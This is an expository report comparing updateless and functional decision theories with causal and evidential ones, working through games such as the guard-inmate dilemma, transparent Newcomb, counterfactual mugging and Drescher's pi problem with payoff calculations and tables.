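*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proves that the agreement between the plan and the causal driver holds for a whole class of problems, so it is not a coincidence of the payoffs. SIA is the self-indication assumption, under which an observer should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers it might be. For the driver, SIA gives the visit weights of 3/5 and 2/5.

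In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the world moves through a series of states until it reaches a terminal one, which determines the utility. In each state the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The agent knows how the environment works but has no memory, so its policy gives a probability for each action based only on the current observation. Taylor assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

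For a given policy, let F(s) be the number of times the agent expects to visit state s, and let Q(s, a) be its expected utility if it takes action a there and follows the policy afterwards. When a causal agent with SIA beliefs receives observation o, it ranks actions by

Σ F(s) · Q(s, a), summed over every state s in which the agent would observe o.

The policy is an equilibrium for this agent if every action it uses on o has the highest possible sum. The best policy must pass this test. Suppose it sometimes takes action a when another action, b, has a higher sum. Moving a tiny probability ε from a to b would raise the policy's expected utility by about ε times the difference between the sums, so the policy could not have been the best.

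Piccione and Rubinstein had published essentially the same result in 1997, as a commenter pointed out to Taylor. The result also applies to predictors, assuming the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, illustrate this with Newcomb's problem. An agent that thinks it has a 1/2 chance of being the predictor's simulation expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more by taking one box, even when it reasons causally. Taylor did not see how to extend the analysis to cases where the agent is not separate from the world in this way, such as an agent that simulates its predictor.

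The ability to randomise also matters. If the driver could only always exit or always continue, his best policy would be to always continue. But at an intersection he would give each location probability 1/2, so exiting would have a causal expected value of 2 and continuing a value of 1. He would then prefer to exit, and the best available policy would no longer be an equilibrium.

Taylor's test covers only small changes to one observation's action at a time, so policies far from the best can pass it. If the driver instead gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 2 for passing both, he should always continue and collect 2. But if he expects always to exit, he is certain that he is at the first intersection and that, after continuing, he would exit at the next one and get 0. He therefore exits and gets 1. A UDT1 or published FDT agent avoids this mistake because its choice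 applies to both intersections.

There are two ways of choosing action by action, and published FDT uses the stronger one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a game in which both can give a different result from choosing a policy. A forgetful player has two possible observations. On one she chooses L, C or R, and on the other X or Y. She gets 5 for the sequence L, R, X and 1 for the sequence R, Y. Any other sequence gets her nothing. If l, r and x are her probabilities of choosing L, R and X, her expected utility is 5lrx + r(1 − x).

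| Policy | Expected utility | Which agents could settle on it |
|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | A causal agent that changes one decision at a time |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | That causal agent, or one that chooses for all decisions with the same observation |
| L or R with equal odds, then X | 5/4 | Either of these agents, or one that chooses a whole policy |

The causal agent can get stuck at 0 because no single change leads to the 5, which requires both L and R. An agent that chooses for every decision with the same observation would notice that mixing L and R is worth 5/4 while X is fixed. It can still get stuck at 1, because reaching the best policy requires changing its responses to both observations. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy is an equilibrium for the agent that chooses by observation, and every such equilibrium is also one for the causal agent.

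Published FDT belongs in the middle row if its graph treats its outputs on different observations as independent and it correctly predicts the outputs it is not choosing. It can then reach any equilibrium of the team with one player per observation, while UDT1.1 selects the best equilibrium.

### What searching every policy costs

Tewolde and colleagues also show why selecting the best equilibrium is difficult. In their example, chance picks one clause from a long list of logical clauses such as "P or not-Q or R". The agent must assign true or false to each of the clause's three variables in turn, and it wins if its answers make the clause true. Each time, it sees only the variable's name and doesn't know which clause was picked or remember its earlier answers. A policy therefore assigns true or false to every variable, and the agent can guarantee a win only if some assignment satisfies the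 whole list.

With 100 variables there are 2^100 policies, and finding one that satisfies every clause is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. An agent that holds its other 99 answers fixed compares only two options at a time, but it may stop at an assignment that no single change improves, even though a very different assignment would satisfy every clause.

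Even in some games with only one observation, finding the best odds for randomising among many actions is NP-hard. The problem would also be hard for published FDT and UDT1.

In the ten-part series *UDT1.01*, which began appearing in 2024, a researcher who posts as Diffractor tries to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor starts from the problem that UDT1.1 has too many environments to consider, as well as too many policies. If what happens next can depend on the agent's entire policy, a full description of the environment needs a separate entry for every policy. One such environment rewards the agent for following one particular policy exactly and punishes any departure. No general shortcut could find that policy, so Diffractor concludes that progress requires ruling out most environments in advance.

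Another drawback of choosing the whole policy at the start is that the agent relies on its least informed beliefs. Abram Demski warns in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that the best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed after only a short time. The agent's early beliefs would need to be at least good enough for it to recognize that it shouldn't commit itself yet.

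### Affine environments

Diffractor's main simplifying assumption is that the environment is affine. A function is affine if it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability a in the red room and probability b in the blue room, and its expected utility is 3 + 5a − 2b. It should choose A in the red room and B in the blue room, and it can work out each choice without considering the other. When expected utility is affine, the best separate choices always form the best policy, so UDT1 is enough to find it.

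For the table game at the start of this section, the expected utility is

4 − 4a − 4b + 14ab.

The last term makes the two choices interact. Raising a changes expected utility at a rate of 14b − 4, which is negative when b is below 2/7 and positive above that. In Dai's coordination game, expected utility is 20(a + b − 2ab), and at a = b = 1/2 neither copy can gain by changing its own odds. They could gain if one raised its probability of A while the other lowered it, but that requires a joint plan.

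Choosing each action separately can find the best policy even when expected utility isn't affine, as long as the interaction between the choices never changes which action is better. In the obedience game, for example, expected utility is 100a + 100b + 300ab, where a and b are the players' probabilities of obeying. Raising either probability increases expected utility, whatever the other probability is.

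Diffractor assumes something weaker than affine expected utility: only that the probability of each next observation is affine in the agent's policy. This reduces the size of the environment's description from doubly exponential to exponential in the length of the problem, but does not make UDT1 optimal. Diffractor's counterexample is a game in which the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, earning 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. Each probability is affine, but the expected utility multiplies two of them:

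0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The best p is 1/4, which yields 9/16. An agent that expects to fight less often than that should fight more, and one that expects to fight more often should fight less.

Diffractor therefore settles for gradual improvement. The agent estimates its current policy, works out which action it should take slightly more often in its present situation, and adjusts. The resulting policy may be better only than similar policies. Diffractor hopes that such policies will usually be good when there are very many situations in which to adjust, because similar methods work well elsewhere, but has no guarantee.

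Published FDT and UDT1.1 can therefore differ because UDT1.1 chooses whole policies only if the agent has at least two possible observations and the better action on one depends on what it does on the other. Even then, published FDT may find the best policy if it has suitable expectations about its other outputs. In the table game, an agent that thinks its copy is equally likely to choose A or B expects 5 from A and 2 from B, so it chooses A, and so does its copy. In Dai's game, the same expectation leaves the agent's options tied. Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for setting these expectations. A UDT1.1 agent doesn't need them because it chooses all its outputs together.

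## Copies given different roles

The copies in the last two sections mostly shared a single payoff, so each wanted what was best for the pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, each twin cares about its own payoff, and the twins cooperate only because they must give the same output. The argument for cooperating is less secure once each twin learns something about itself that is not true of the other.

### The guard-inmate dilemma

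The LessWrong post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game of this kind. Someone clones a deterministic agent, and a random draw then makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate. Each copy learns its own role and must cooperate or defect without communicating. The payoffs are:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
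| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would get in the same position. Apart from this bonus, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

According to the post, published FDT leads both copies to defect. The argument goes as follows:

1. Under equation (4), an agent intervenes on the variable for its procedure's output given its own observation.
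2. The guard and the inmate have different observations, so the graph contains two such variables, one for each role.
3. Neither variable depends on the other, because a function can consistently return one action for guards and another for inmates.
4. When the guard supposes that its own output is different, it therefore leaves the inmate's action unchanged.
5. With the inmate's action held fixed, the guard gets more by defecting. The inmate reasons in the same way, so the guard ends up with 0 and the inmate with −1.

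A UDT1.1 agent compares four policies using its beliefs from before the draw, when it had an even chance of either role. On average, cooperating in both roles is worth (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, defecting in both is worth −0.5, and cooperating in only one is worth 0.5. Both copies therefore cooperate, and unlike in Dai's coordination game, no two policies tie for best.

### Whether an FDT agent would remain one

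Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent using the correct decision theory to want to keep using it. They criticise CDT because a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would want to stop using CDT beforehand. A theory with this defect, they write, "is not a strong candidate for the normative theory of rational choice". FDT agents are supposed to act as they would ideally have precommitted to act. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, an FDT agent never wants to change its theory in a fair problem, meaning one where its beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem.

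The post applies the same test to FDT. The guard-inmate dilemma seems fair, because the payoffs depend only on what the copies do. An agent that knows the game is coming expects 3.5 if its copies cooperate in either role, but only −0.5 if they both defect. It would therefore prefer not to follow FDT as published when the game begins.

Under published FDT, an agent should make this change if it can do so early enough. Until the draw, both copies have the same observation, so a single variable determines whether they adopt a rule such as "cooperate in either role". Adopting the rule is then an ordinary action, and the best one available. The difficulty arises if the copies learn their roles before they can commit. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that its agents don't need binding precommitments, so this would be a real failure if the post is right that the copies defect.

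### Whose payoff the guard counts

Getting from independence to defection also requires assuming that the guard counts only its own payoff. The post does not state this assumption, which is hard to reconcile with an updateless reading of FDT.

The post's author found it unclear whether the paper's FDT is fully updateless. Equation (4) does not condition on the observation, but the paper's general formula for expected utility includes it for all three theories. The author therefore assumed, in FDT's favour, that the agent evaluates outcomes without updating. On that assumption, a copy that learns it is the guard should still count the cases in which the draw would have made it the inmate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples, the agent likewise keeps counting outcomes in which it would have seen something else.

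In this game, the guard's output then matters in two ways. It determines what the copy does if it is the guard, and what its twin does if the copy is the inmate. Suppose that the procedure returns "cooperate" for inmates with probability p. The expected payoffs of the two outputs for guards are

cooperate: 3.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 3p

defect: 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

Cooperating is better by 1 + 2p, whatever p is. The same calculation for the inmate's output favours cooperating. An agent that applies equation (4) without updating on its role therefore cooperates, even though it chooses a single action and treats the two outputs as independent.

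A policy-choosing agent would also act differently if each copy cared only about the payoff in its own role, as one could argue a selfish agent should. The guard would prefer the policy "guard defects, inmate cooperates", which gives it 6, and the inmate would prefer the reverse, which gives it 5. Each copy would then follow its own part of the policy it prefers, so both would defect.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make the general point that an agent that wants to act as it would have precommitted to act must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision and also stop conditioning on its observations. They write that choosing a policy while still conditioning "will not have the desired effect".

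With these payoffs, the two theories differ only if the published FDT agent has taken its role into account and the UDT1.1 agent has not. The post's summary says that FDT updates here and UDT doesn't, but its main argument attributes the difference to choosing an action instead of a policy. That explanation seems wrong for these payoffs, although it is right for the modified version of the game below.

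### Linking the two choices

Suppose that the guard does count only its own payoff. It might still cooperate if its graph connected its output to the inmate's.

The post considers a graph in which the guard's output and the inmate's output both depend on a further computation, C. This doesn't help an agent that follows FDT as published, because a "do" intervention cuts every arrow leading into the variable that the agent sets. When the guard supposes that its output is "cooperate", its beliefs about C don't change, so its beliefs about the inmate don't change either.

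An agent that conditioned on its output, as Dai prefers, would keep this connection, because it would treat its own cooperation as evidence about C, and so about the other copy. Suppose each copy thinks the other will match its action with probability r. The guard expects 4r − 4(1 − r) from cooperating and 6(1 − r) from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above 5/7. The inmate has the same threshold because the bonus cancels out. Evidential reasoning can therefore lead both copies to cooperate even if each chooses a single action and cares only about its own role.

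Another repair is to treat both roles as the same input. Adding 1 to all of an agent's payoffs doesn't change its best action, so the guard and the inmate face the same decision in every respect that matters to them. If they removed the bonus from the description before applying FDT, a single variable would determine what both do. The guard would then compare 4 with 0, and the inmate 3 with −1, so both would cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues note that updating makes no difference when twins play a game without observations, and this repair turns the guard-inmate dilemma back into such a game.

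A commenter in a 2026 LessWrong thread on FDT gives a more careful argument for ignoring this kind of detail. Twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. The twin in the red room imagines a complete record of the FDT computation that leads it to cooperate. If it swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record, the result is still a valid computation, for an agent in the blue room whose twin is in the red one. FDT must therefore give the same answer in both rooms, so the twin in the red room can conclude that the other will cooperate if it does.

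Swapping the words "guard" and "inmate" isn't quite enough, since the numbers in the payoff table also differ. But the agent can also prove that a constant bonus doesn't change which action FDT selects. With this extra step, the argument seems to answer the post's third premise. Some functions do return different actions for guards and inmates, but FDT makes the same comparison in both roles. It remains unclear whether an agent should preserve this symmetry when it supposes that FDT's output is different, because that depends on the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

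Even much simpler cases need some repair of this kind. Twins in separate rooms nearly always see slightly different things, such as a scratch on one of the walls. If every such difference created a separate variable with no link to the others, published FDT would rarely treat two agents as twins. But ignoring too many differences can also make the copies fail. In Dai's coordination game, the copies' numbers don't change either copy's incentives, yet the copies can win only by using them. Equation (4) takes the observation x as given and has no rule for which details of x to keep.

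A policy-choosing agent doesn't need such a rule. It can keep every detail, because it can choose either a policy that uses the detail or one that ignores it. A commenter on the guard-inmate post recommended this solution, citing Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote about preferring policies. The commenter thought the problem wasn't intrinsic to FDT, because simpler versions of both theories had it and the same change would fix both.

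The post's author agreed that intervening on a policy variable seemed to work and added a correction to the post's introduction, but was disappointed that the paper had not presented FDT this way. The self-endorsement argument therefore applies at most to the published equation. Policy FDT, like UDT1.1, cooperates in both roles.

### When the best policy sacrifices one copy

This example, constructed for this report, has simpler payoffs, one of which can vary. Two copies get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The guard gets an extra 1 in every case.

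Now raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 5. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma for each copy, but a different policy is best on average:

| Policy | Average payoff when temptation is 3 | Average payoff when temptation is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Guard defects, inmate cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Guard cooperates, inmate defects | 2 | 3 |
| Defect in both roles | 1.5 | 1.5 |

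At the higher temptation, the two mixed policies tie for first place. A UDT1.1 agent picks one of them by its tie-breaking rule, and one copy then exploits the other. If the rule favours the guard, the guard gets 6 and the inmate gets 0. If it favours the inmate, the inmate gets 5 and the guard gets 1. Before the bonus, a mixed policy beats mutual cooperation whenever the payoffs of the exploiter and the exploited copy add up to more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. (Definitions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma often exclude such payoffs, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.)

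This version does separate choosing an action from choosing a policy. The next table shows two copies' average payoff under each combination of methods, assuming that a copy choosing a single action thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| What each copy chooses | Payoff it counts | Result when temptation is 3 | Result when temptation is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | Its own role's | 1.5 | 1.5 |
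| A policy | Its own role's | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| An action | The average over both roles | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A policy | The average over both roles | 2.5 | 3 |

When the temptation payoff is 3, the result depends only on whether the copies count their own role's payoff or the average payoff. When it is 5, they get the best result only if they choose a policy and count the average. A copy that chooses a single action to maximize the average should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is below 3/4, and defect if it thinks the probability is higher. Two copies with the same expectations will therefore act alike, earning 2.5 each if both cooperate or 1.5 each if both defect.

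The self-endorsement argument now works even against a published FDT agent that doesn't update on its role. If the agent expects to play this game, it should prefer its copies to follow UDT1.1, which earns 3. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat published FDT as selecting the whole decision rule, which would hide the difference between published FDT and UDT1.1 in this game.

Treating the two roles as one input also lowers the copies' average payoff in this version, because the copies then have to follow the same instructions. The best they can do is to cooperate with probability 3/4 each, for an average of 2.625. The bonus still doesn't affect either copy's incentives, but the labels "guard" and "inmate" are now useful because they let the copies act differently.

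### Choosing as if ignorant of one's role

It is less clear that the exploited copy should follow the policy. In the original guard-inmate dilemma, both copies can approve of cooperating even after learning their roles, because the guard gets 4 instead of 0 and the inmate gets 3 instead of −1. With the higher temptation, an inmate that cooperates while the guard defects gets 0 instead of the 1 it could have gotten by defecting. The policy had a good expected payoff before the roles were drawn, but it requires this copy to accept a lower payoff after the draw.

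The 2026 LessWrong thread has a simpler case, in which neither copy has to predict the other. Someone copies a person and asks one of the copies to choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two scoops for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person would want the chosen copy to pick the two scoops for the other copy, because with an even chance of being either copy, they expect one scoop from that choice and half a scoop from the alternative. Afterwards, a chosen copy that cares only about itself would take the single scoop. The commenter who gave the example thought that FDT, like every other decision rule, becomes somewhat incoherent for agents with this kind of selfishness, and preferred to care about both copies.

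An agent that cares equally about both copies has no conflict, because learning its role doesn't change what it wants. The conflict arises for an agent that identifies with whichever copy it turns out to be. UDT1.1 resolves it by continuing to use the average payoff, so each copy acts as if it cared about both.

Demski states UDT's standard as "evaluate expected utility of policies according to the prior". The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to a similar standard that Demski had proposed for FDT. In his example, someone expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but tastes both and prefers the hummus. Judging the choice by the earlier belief seems to favour avocado, which is absurd.

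The objection works against judging a single choice by outdated beliefs, but not against judging policies. Before the tasting, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich turns out to taste better, which leads to hummus. Learning one's role is a harder case because a selfish copy that learns it is the inmate stops wanting the guard to do well, whereas learning that a sandwich tastes good helps the agent get what it wanted all along. The best policy can use the role to decide who cooperates, but it will not give the inmate's interests more weight once the inmate knows its role.

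The main argument for following the policy anyway is that the agent would have committed to it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to precommit to an action, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had. The argument is persuasive for the original dilemma, where both copies gain from being agents that behave this way. It is weaker for the exploited inmate, which gets less than it would if both copies defected and has no reason to accept the loss except that it might have been the guard.

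*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests reading this family of theories as being about which commitments to make. On that reading, UDT1.1 seems right about which policy the agent should commit to before the draw, even when that policy sacrifices one role. But an inmate that never made the commitment would not necessarily be irrational to defect.

In the guard-inmate dilemma, the even odds come from a real draw after the cloning, but other games have no such draw. *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix* describes a human playing against an alien that values only paperclips. Mutual cooperation costs two billion human lives and two paperclips. If the human defects and the alien cooperates, nobody dies and the alien loses eight paperclips. In another game, with different players, the human side has only a few cents at stake and the alien side has hundreds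 of paperclips. Both sides would do better overall if the player with less to lose always gave way, but the players in each game don't know that the other game exists.

One commenter argued that if two UDT agents each thought they were equally likely to be on either side of such a game, the player with less at stake should give way, even if only one game ever took place. Another commenter asked what evidence a player has that the chances are equal, when it knows only that it faces one lopsided game. The first replied by asking what evidence there is that the chances favour the player.

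Neither side can settle this from the definition of UDT1.1, because it takes the prior as given. An agent that has always known its role has no earlier, uncertain beliefs to use as its prior. Someone would have to choose a prior that treats the role as uncertain, and the choice affects what the agent does. In the constructed game with a temptation of 5, an agent that gives probability w to being the guard values "guard defects, inmate cooperates" at 6w and "guard cooperates, inmate defects" at 5 − 4w. These values are equal only when w is 1/2. If each copy's prior makes its own role even slightly more likely, each will select the policy under which it exploits the other, and both will defect.

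## Predictors and what the agent has already seen

In the guard-inmate dilemma, much depended on whether a copy that knew its role still took into account the role it might have had. A single agent faces a similar question when, before acting, it sees what a predictor has done. In the best-known problems of this kind, the agent's best response to one observation doesn't depend on its response to any other. Choosing an action therefore gives the same result as choosing a policy, so the effect of updating is easier to see.

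### Transparent boxes

In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot see whether box B contains $1,000,000. Gary Drescher's 2006 version makes both boxes transparent. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise she leaves box B empty. The agent arrives and sees two full boxes.

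Taking both boxes now yields $1,001,000, and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the most common view. But they hold that an FDT agent should leave the $1,000.

The FDT agent intervenes on its output for the observation "full". The prediction depends on that output, and what the agent sees depends on the prediction. If the agent takes the $1,000 whenever box B is empty, the expected values are

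take only B when both are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

take both when both are full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

When the agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines a situation in which box B is probably empty, even though it can see that box B is full. Suppose it would take both boxes with probability q if it saw that box B was empty. Its expected total is then $990,000 + $10q if it takes only box B when that box is full, and $10,010 + $990q if it takes both. The first is larger for every q, so the agent's response to an empty box doesn't change which choice is better. UDT1 and UDT1.1 lead to the same choice because the predictor in the world program calls S with the input "full".

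### Does FDT update?

A reader of the FDT paper could reasonably doubt that the theory allows this calculation. Before separating CDT, EDT and FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares give a general formula for expected utility, their equation (1):

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o), summed over every outcome o.

x is the observation, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in a hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after receiving x. If the agent takes this to mean that x is true in every scenario it considers, then box B is full in all of them, and the agent should take both boxes. The paper also allows an agent's model of the world to be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far", which suggests the same reading.

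Equation (4), by contrast, uses x only to pick a variable, and in their discussion of the transparent boxes Yudkowsky and Soares state outright that their FDT agent doesn't condition on what it sees. Yet the expression they write for this problem is

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a), OBS = full),

with the observation back among the conditions. Taken literally, this is $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one, so the agent should take both. Their calculation ignores the extra condition and has the agent take one.

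The extra condition is probably a slip, because Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that FDT agents never expect new information to make them worse off. This would be false of an agent that conditioned in this way, since it would take both boxes on seeing them full and so should pay for a blindfold. Published FDT is therefore updateless, as its defining equation suggests.

MacDermott and colleagues treat the other reading as a separate theory, updateful FDT, and know of no earlier statement of it. An updateful FDT agent that sees the full box conditions on its being full and takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues also warn against confusing updatefulness with a different feature of published FDT, which is that it chooses a single action for the current observation.

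An agent can update in more than one way. In the expression above, the agent supposes an output first and then keeps only the cases in which box B is full. An agent could instead learn what it can from the full box, then suppose a different output and recompute everything that depends on it, including the contents of the box. If this agent expects to take only box B, it infers from the full box that the predictor was right this time. It then reasons that taking both boxes would have led a correct predictor to leave box B empty, so it takes only B. But if it expects to take both boxes, it infers that the predictor was wrong, and the same method leads it to take both.

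With a 99% accurate predictor, this agent takes only box B as long as it had assigned more than about a 1% probability to doing so. Published FDT makes the same choice without the agent predicting its own action.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people react differently to the same problem in another setting. In a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot enforce this, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

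Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. If it can foresee this, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it behind. An FDT agent pays. The expected values of the two outputs for "in the city" are

pay: −0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,990

refuse: −0.99 × $1,000,000 = −$990,000.

Paying is better by $979,010, the same advantage as taking one box in the transparent-box problem. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome turns this problem into that one. Dying in the desert becomes finding $1,000 and an empty box, paying the driver becomes taking only box B, and cheating her becomes taking both full boxes.

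Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one story draws attention to death in the desert and the other to the money left behind. Cheating someone who has saved your life also seems immoral. But if the agent's utilities already include everything it cares about, there is no decision-theoretic reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Counterfactual mugging

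In both of these problems, the agent that gives up $1,000 has already received something worth far more. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has received nothing when it is asked to pay. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, so Omega asks for the $100.

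In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes this as a world program that starts with a balance of $100 and runs once for each side of the coin. If Omega predicts perfectly, the balances are:

| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT1 agent pays. It has received the input "heads", but it still counts the run where the coin lands tails, because its output affects the prediction there. Omega doesn't need to be very accurate, since paying is better as long as it raises the chance of a "pays" prediction by more than one percentage point.

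UDT1.1 gives the same answer, since the agent has a choice only on heads. Published FDT does too, if the agent's graph has an arrow from its output on "heads" to Omega's prediction. The coin keeps its prior probability of 1/2, and the agent compares $5,050 with $100.

Under updateful FDT, the agent refuses to pay. The coin doesn't depend on the agent's output, so once the agent has conditioned on heads, supposing a different output doesn't make tails possible again. The agent therefore compares losing nothing with losing $100. Whether the agent updates before or after supposing an output also makes no difference here, so counterfactual mugging is a cleaner test of updating than the transparent boxes. FDT and UDT disagree about counterfactual mugging only if "FDT" means the updateful version.

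With a coin, it is clear what the agent should have believed beforehand. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, so Omega has to predict what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. A commenter asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit, and how anyone could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. The commenter later decided that even the version with pi has no objective answer, because Omega's prediction would depend on the details of Omega's program.

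An updateless agent could use the beliefs it held before it calculated the digit. But the UDT formulas don't specify how much mathematics the agent should already know.

### Drescher's digit of pi

Drescher used a digit of pi to expose a different problem, in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky has the agent choose as though it controlled a computation's output, so it needs to know which other computations depend on its own. Drescher's 2010 post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, under which another computation depends on the agent's if, given what one already knows, supposing various outputs for the agent's computation lets one infer something new about the other's output.

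Drescher's problem again has two transparent boxes. The predictor runs an infallible simulation to find out whether the agent would take only one box on seeing the million. She also picks a digit of pi too far along for the agent to know, so the agent gives it a 0.1 chance of being zero. She puts the million in box B if either the simulated agent takes one box or the digit is zero, but not both. The agent knows all this, sees the million, and strongly prefers that the digit be zero.

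The agent sees that the box is full, so it knows that exactly one of the two conditions is true. If it takes one box, the digit can't be zero. If it takes both boxes, the digit must be zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on the agent's decision. A TDT agent that cares enough about the digit will take both boxes, as if its choice could change pi.

Dai responded with a world program in which the agent gets a bonus of $1 billion if the digit is zero. Its payoffs are:

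| Output on "full" | Digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Digit is not zero (probability 0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Box B empty: $1,000,001,000 | Box B full: $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Take both boxes | Box B full: $1,001,001,000 | Box B empty: $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

An agent that conditions on the full box compares only the two outcomes in which box B is full. It expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,001,001,000 from taking both, so it takes both. A UDT1 agent compares the averages and takes one box, which is better by $799,100. The bonus adds $100 million to each average because the digit has the same chance of being zero whatever the agent does. The UDT1 agent never treats the full box as evidence about the digit, so it has no reason to think it controls the digit.

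Under published FDT, the agent also takes one box if the graph has no arrow from the agent's output to the digit. But the paper's expression with the extra condition "OBS = full" would bring the problem back, because it compares only outcomes with a full box. Drescher agreed with the answer from Dai's program but worried that the program assumed in advance what depends on the agent's decision.

Yudkowsky proposed two repairs to TDT. One was to work out which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat the full box as a physical event with arrows leading into it from both the simulation and the digit. If the agent supposed a different output, the contents of the box would change but the digit would not.

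This repair requires the agent to treat mathematical facts differently if it learned them by observation, and Drescher doubted that the distinction was meaningful. Someone who learns from an automatic theorem prover that a conjecture is true has observed a computer, but has surely also learned some mathematics. The predictor could even tell an agent whose eyes are closed that she had derived the contents of the box from the laws of physics. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked a bit ad hoc. UDT and published FDT don't need the rule here because they don't use the observation as evidence, but they still need an M or a graph on which the digit is independent of the agent's output.

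### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues separate updating from dependence more systematically. In their classification, an evidential theory conditions on the agent's choice, a causal theory intervenes on it in a model of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes in a model that also includes logical dependence. Each kind has an updateful and an updateless form. Ordinary EDT and CDT are updateful, while "FDT" means the updateless form. The six theories give these answers:

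| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Only updating matters for the transparent boxes, where the three updateful theories have the agent take both boxes and the three updateless ones have it take one. In the twin problem, only the kind of dependence matters, and both causal theories lead to defection. Updateless CDT has the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem because the agent's policy physically influences the prediction, but that policy has no physical influence on the twin's policy, so the agent defects.

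The table has no separate row for UDT. MacDermott and colleagues remark that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but that UDT and FDT seem to rely on the same notion of dependence, so they would group it with FDT. Even if one classified UDT as updateless EDT, it would give the same answers as FDT on all three problems in the table, so these problems can't distinguish the two theories.

### Predictions the agent could falsify

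Showing an agent a prediction about itself can make a problem impossible. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box, and the agent sees whether B is full before choosing. If the agent takes one box when B is empty and both when B is full, any prediction she makes will be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that she is nearly always right.

One solution is to ban agents from following such rules. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to have the predictor forecast the agent's decision rule, meaning how it would respond to what it might see, instead of the decision itself. In Drescher's version of the transparent boxes, the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to seeing two full boxes. The contrary agent would take both, so the predictor leaves box B empty, and the agent then takes only that box. The forecast is still correct,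 because it didn't cover what the agent would do on seeing an empty box.

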